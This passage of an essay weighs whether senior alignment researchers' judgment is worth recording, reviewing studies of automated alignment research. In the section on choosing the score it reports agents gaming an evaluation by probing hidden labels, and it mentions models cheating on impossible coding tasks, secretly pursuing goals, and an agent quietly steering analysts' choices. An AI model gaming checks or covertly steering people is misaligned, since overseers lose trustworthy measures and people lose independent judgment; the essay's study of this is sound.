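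The result did not carry over to production scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried only one method, one of the top performers, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by half a point, which could easily be noise. They used a simple way of extracting the model's preferences and suspect that a better one would have helped.

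Several of the agents' successes came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Agents that followed a record of these expectations would have skipped those directions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think it is debatable whether such problems need taste or just a diverse set of attempts. People still helped by giving each agent a different starting point, without which the agents made much less progress. A vague hint was enough, and a detailed list of ideas drawn up in advance made the results worse.

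The next experiment compared the agents with more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to whatever the user believes) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants). The best methods closed from 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. Scores for all ten faults also improved on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

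For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours to write up each idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of these faults, every human idea scored zero, because each one either didn't help or failed a check on the model's general abilities.

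This isn't evidence that the agents' individual ideas were better. The researchers could not test or revise their proposals, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Suppose human and AI ideas were equally good on average, with four human ideas and 150 AI ideas for each fault. The best of the 154 would come from the AI 97% of the time, and the AI would win on all seven faults about five times in six. The agents' methods weren't independent, since each built on earlier results, but the number of attempts alone could explain the outcome. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct, and that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

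Another result is harder to dismiss. The study compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that didn't, and the two groups did about equally well. In a smaller test on jailbreaks, giving the five agents five different human ideas widened the search at first, but they converged on the same kind of method within about 20 attempts. The agents were free to abandon the human idea, so this shows that a good start didn't matter much when alternatives were easy to try.

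The work is also moving closer to production models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, and the released model scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the score is weaker evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

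### Choosing the score

Someone still has to decide what to measure, and both experiments had problems with this. In the April experiment, the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so they worked out hidden labels by changing one answer and seeing whether the score rose. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher altogether. The researchers were experienced, but none of them predicted these tricks in their own test.

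In August, a method failed the check on general abilities only if the loss was too large to be noise, and the winning methods all passed. But the models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check had so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues state this plainly, but a reader who saw only that the methods had passed would miss it. One would hope that a senior researcher would notice that every case moved in the same direction.

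The deception detector has the same problem. Agents trying to improve it on the original data would probably have pushed its score past 96% within hours, but they would have had no reason to make it detect deception until somebody added the honest mistakes. Anthropic expects evaluation, rather than thinking of ideas, to become the core bottleneck in alignment research.

If so, a record of which methods senior researchers favour will quickly lose value for problems with a clear score. Their memory of what has failed may also matter less, because the agents log every failed attempt by default. A record of how researchers choose a measure and when they stop trusting it should stay useful for longer.

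### When errors may go unseen

Much alignment research has no score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their main example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't safely find out by deploying the system and waiting, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the system itself.

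Senior researchers also have to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system is safe but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. As an invented example, suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that the system is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%. A researcher who missed the assumption could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100, even if every paper was sound on its own terms.

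Fields such as physics recover from poor judgment because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Alignment may not get such a correction in time, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

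This supports the second premise, since results can't easily replace judgment on these tasks. But it also undermines the first, so the case for using recorded judgment as a training target is weakest on the tasks that most need judgment. If human judgment is systematically flawed here, a model that learns to satisfy senior researchers will make mistakes that they don't notice and so approve. Safety researchers' low agreement about proposals also makes it hard to say whose judgment the model should match.

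Bowkis and colleagues argue from examples of current models' errors, such as attempts to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and don't measure how often such errors occur. They acknowledge that these errors are mostly easy to catch, but their argument is about what happens as the work becomes harder to check.

They suggest one use for records that doesn't assume senior researchers are right. A group could choose a finished project whose outcome is known but which the AI system has never seen, give the system the notes, code and documents up to the middle, and ask it to continue. People could do the same as a comparison. The project's outcome would then be used to judge the senior researchers' recorded choices along with the others. This would only work for projects that reached a clear outcome, and a finished project is less likely to be one of the hardest.

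### How long AI will need the judgment

By the time a group has recorded the judgment, AI systems may no longer need it. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. Anthropic found 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unproductive direction before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better.

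The judge preferred the step suggested by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's step 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%. These figures don't mean that the models have better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had turned out badly, while nobody had tried the model's step.

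According to a footnote, on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't simply favour Claude. If a share *q* of a researcher's choices are poor, and the model wins 64% of the time on those, it would win 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of all comparisons. That reaches half only if *q* is about 68%, and presumably few researchers go wrong two-thirds of the time. This estimate is rough because it treats the two win rates as though they belonged to the same model. The comparison does show that models were getting better at noticing a way out of a bad direction, which makes them useful as a second opinion.

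More recent evidence puts AI ahead on part of research taste. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same AI coder carried out the experiments for all the models. Sherburn measures taste by how much computing the experiments need, so reaching the same score with half the computing counts as twice the taste.

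The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. On this measure, the best models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025. Based on final scores, however, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

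Sherburn's definition of taste includes picking interesting problems, but *TasteVal* gives everyone the problem. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong and colleagues found nearly the reverse in computer science, where AI models' proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the concrete approach. They used mostly small models that couldn't run experiments, and they measured resemblance to published papers, so the two results may not conflict. Still, it is too early to say that choosing questions is the one part of taste that AI lacks.

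Anthropic judged in its safety evaluation that the Claude 5.1 models, which it has since replaced, were still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The best model that Baig and colleagues tested in August also did worse than the human researchers at judging safety proposals. The third premise therefore looks false for designing experiments on a fixed problem with a score. It's probably still true for choosing safety problems and deciding what the results mean, though that may change soon.

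AI may have changed beyond recognition by the time one researcher has made enough decisions to train a model on, which favours cheap records over ambitious ones. A 15-minute weekly interview would cost under $2,000 a year per person at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. A senior researcher's time is worth more, but even at five times the price, the interviews would pay for themselves if they saved a small team a couple of weeks on a bad project.

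### Preserving one generation's mistakes

The main danger of successfully recording senior researchers' judgment is that people will keep following it after it is wrong. A model trained in 1880 on the best physicists' judgment would have recommended more work on the aether. Some current safety assumption may be just as mistaken, and senior researchers may be less likely than others to recognize it.

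Mentors already pass on mistakes without any records, but each reaches only a few apprentices, while thousands of copies of a model could apply the same mistaken preference at once. For example, the experts in Wen and colleagues' study could easily have taught a model to favour impressive mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with the same training tend to make related errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

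AI agents that do research already lean towards established ideas, even without training on a senior researcher's taste. In the August experiment, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy followed the same published approach, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family of methods. When Chen and colleagues rejected proposals that an AI judge found unsurprising, the winning method for power seeking did much better in the audit, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Departing from convention sometimes leads to better results, as it did for newcomers who entered a field after a star scientist's death, but nobody knows in advance when it will.

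A defender of records could reply that a record can be a reference to argue with rather than an instruction. A newcomer who reads that a senior researcher rejected a method in 2026 because it failed on small models can check whether that reason still holds. With no record, the newcomer may hear only a rumour that the method was rejected, without a reason they can check. This reply is good for a written record that includes reasons, dates and dissent, but much weaker for a trained model that gives only a verdict.

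However, people may not argue much. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Several of their choices had two reasonable options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Anthropic had randomly decided which option the agent would favour, without telling the analysts. The analysts followed the agent's preference on almost all of their decisions, and about half of those surveyed later considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's.

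Both options were reasonable, so the analysts had little reason to resist, and they might have resisted a bad option more. But many research choices are also between reasonable options. If an agent built on a senior researcher's records nudged every newcomer towards the same one, the field would explore less, even though nobody had made an identifiable mistake.

A laboratory could test whether its researchers do argue with the record. It could choose 20 old decisions, five of which turned out badly, and randomly assign junior researchers to three groups. One would see the senior researcher's written reasons from the time, one would get advice from a model trained on the records, and one would decide alone. If the first two groups repeated the bad decisions more often than the third, the record would be passing on mistakes. The laboratory could then try having researchers write down their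 own choice before they open the record, which takes a few minutes and gives them a position to argue from.
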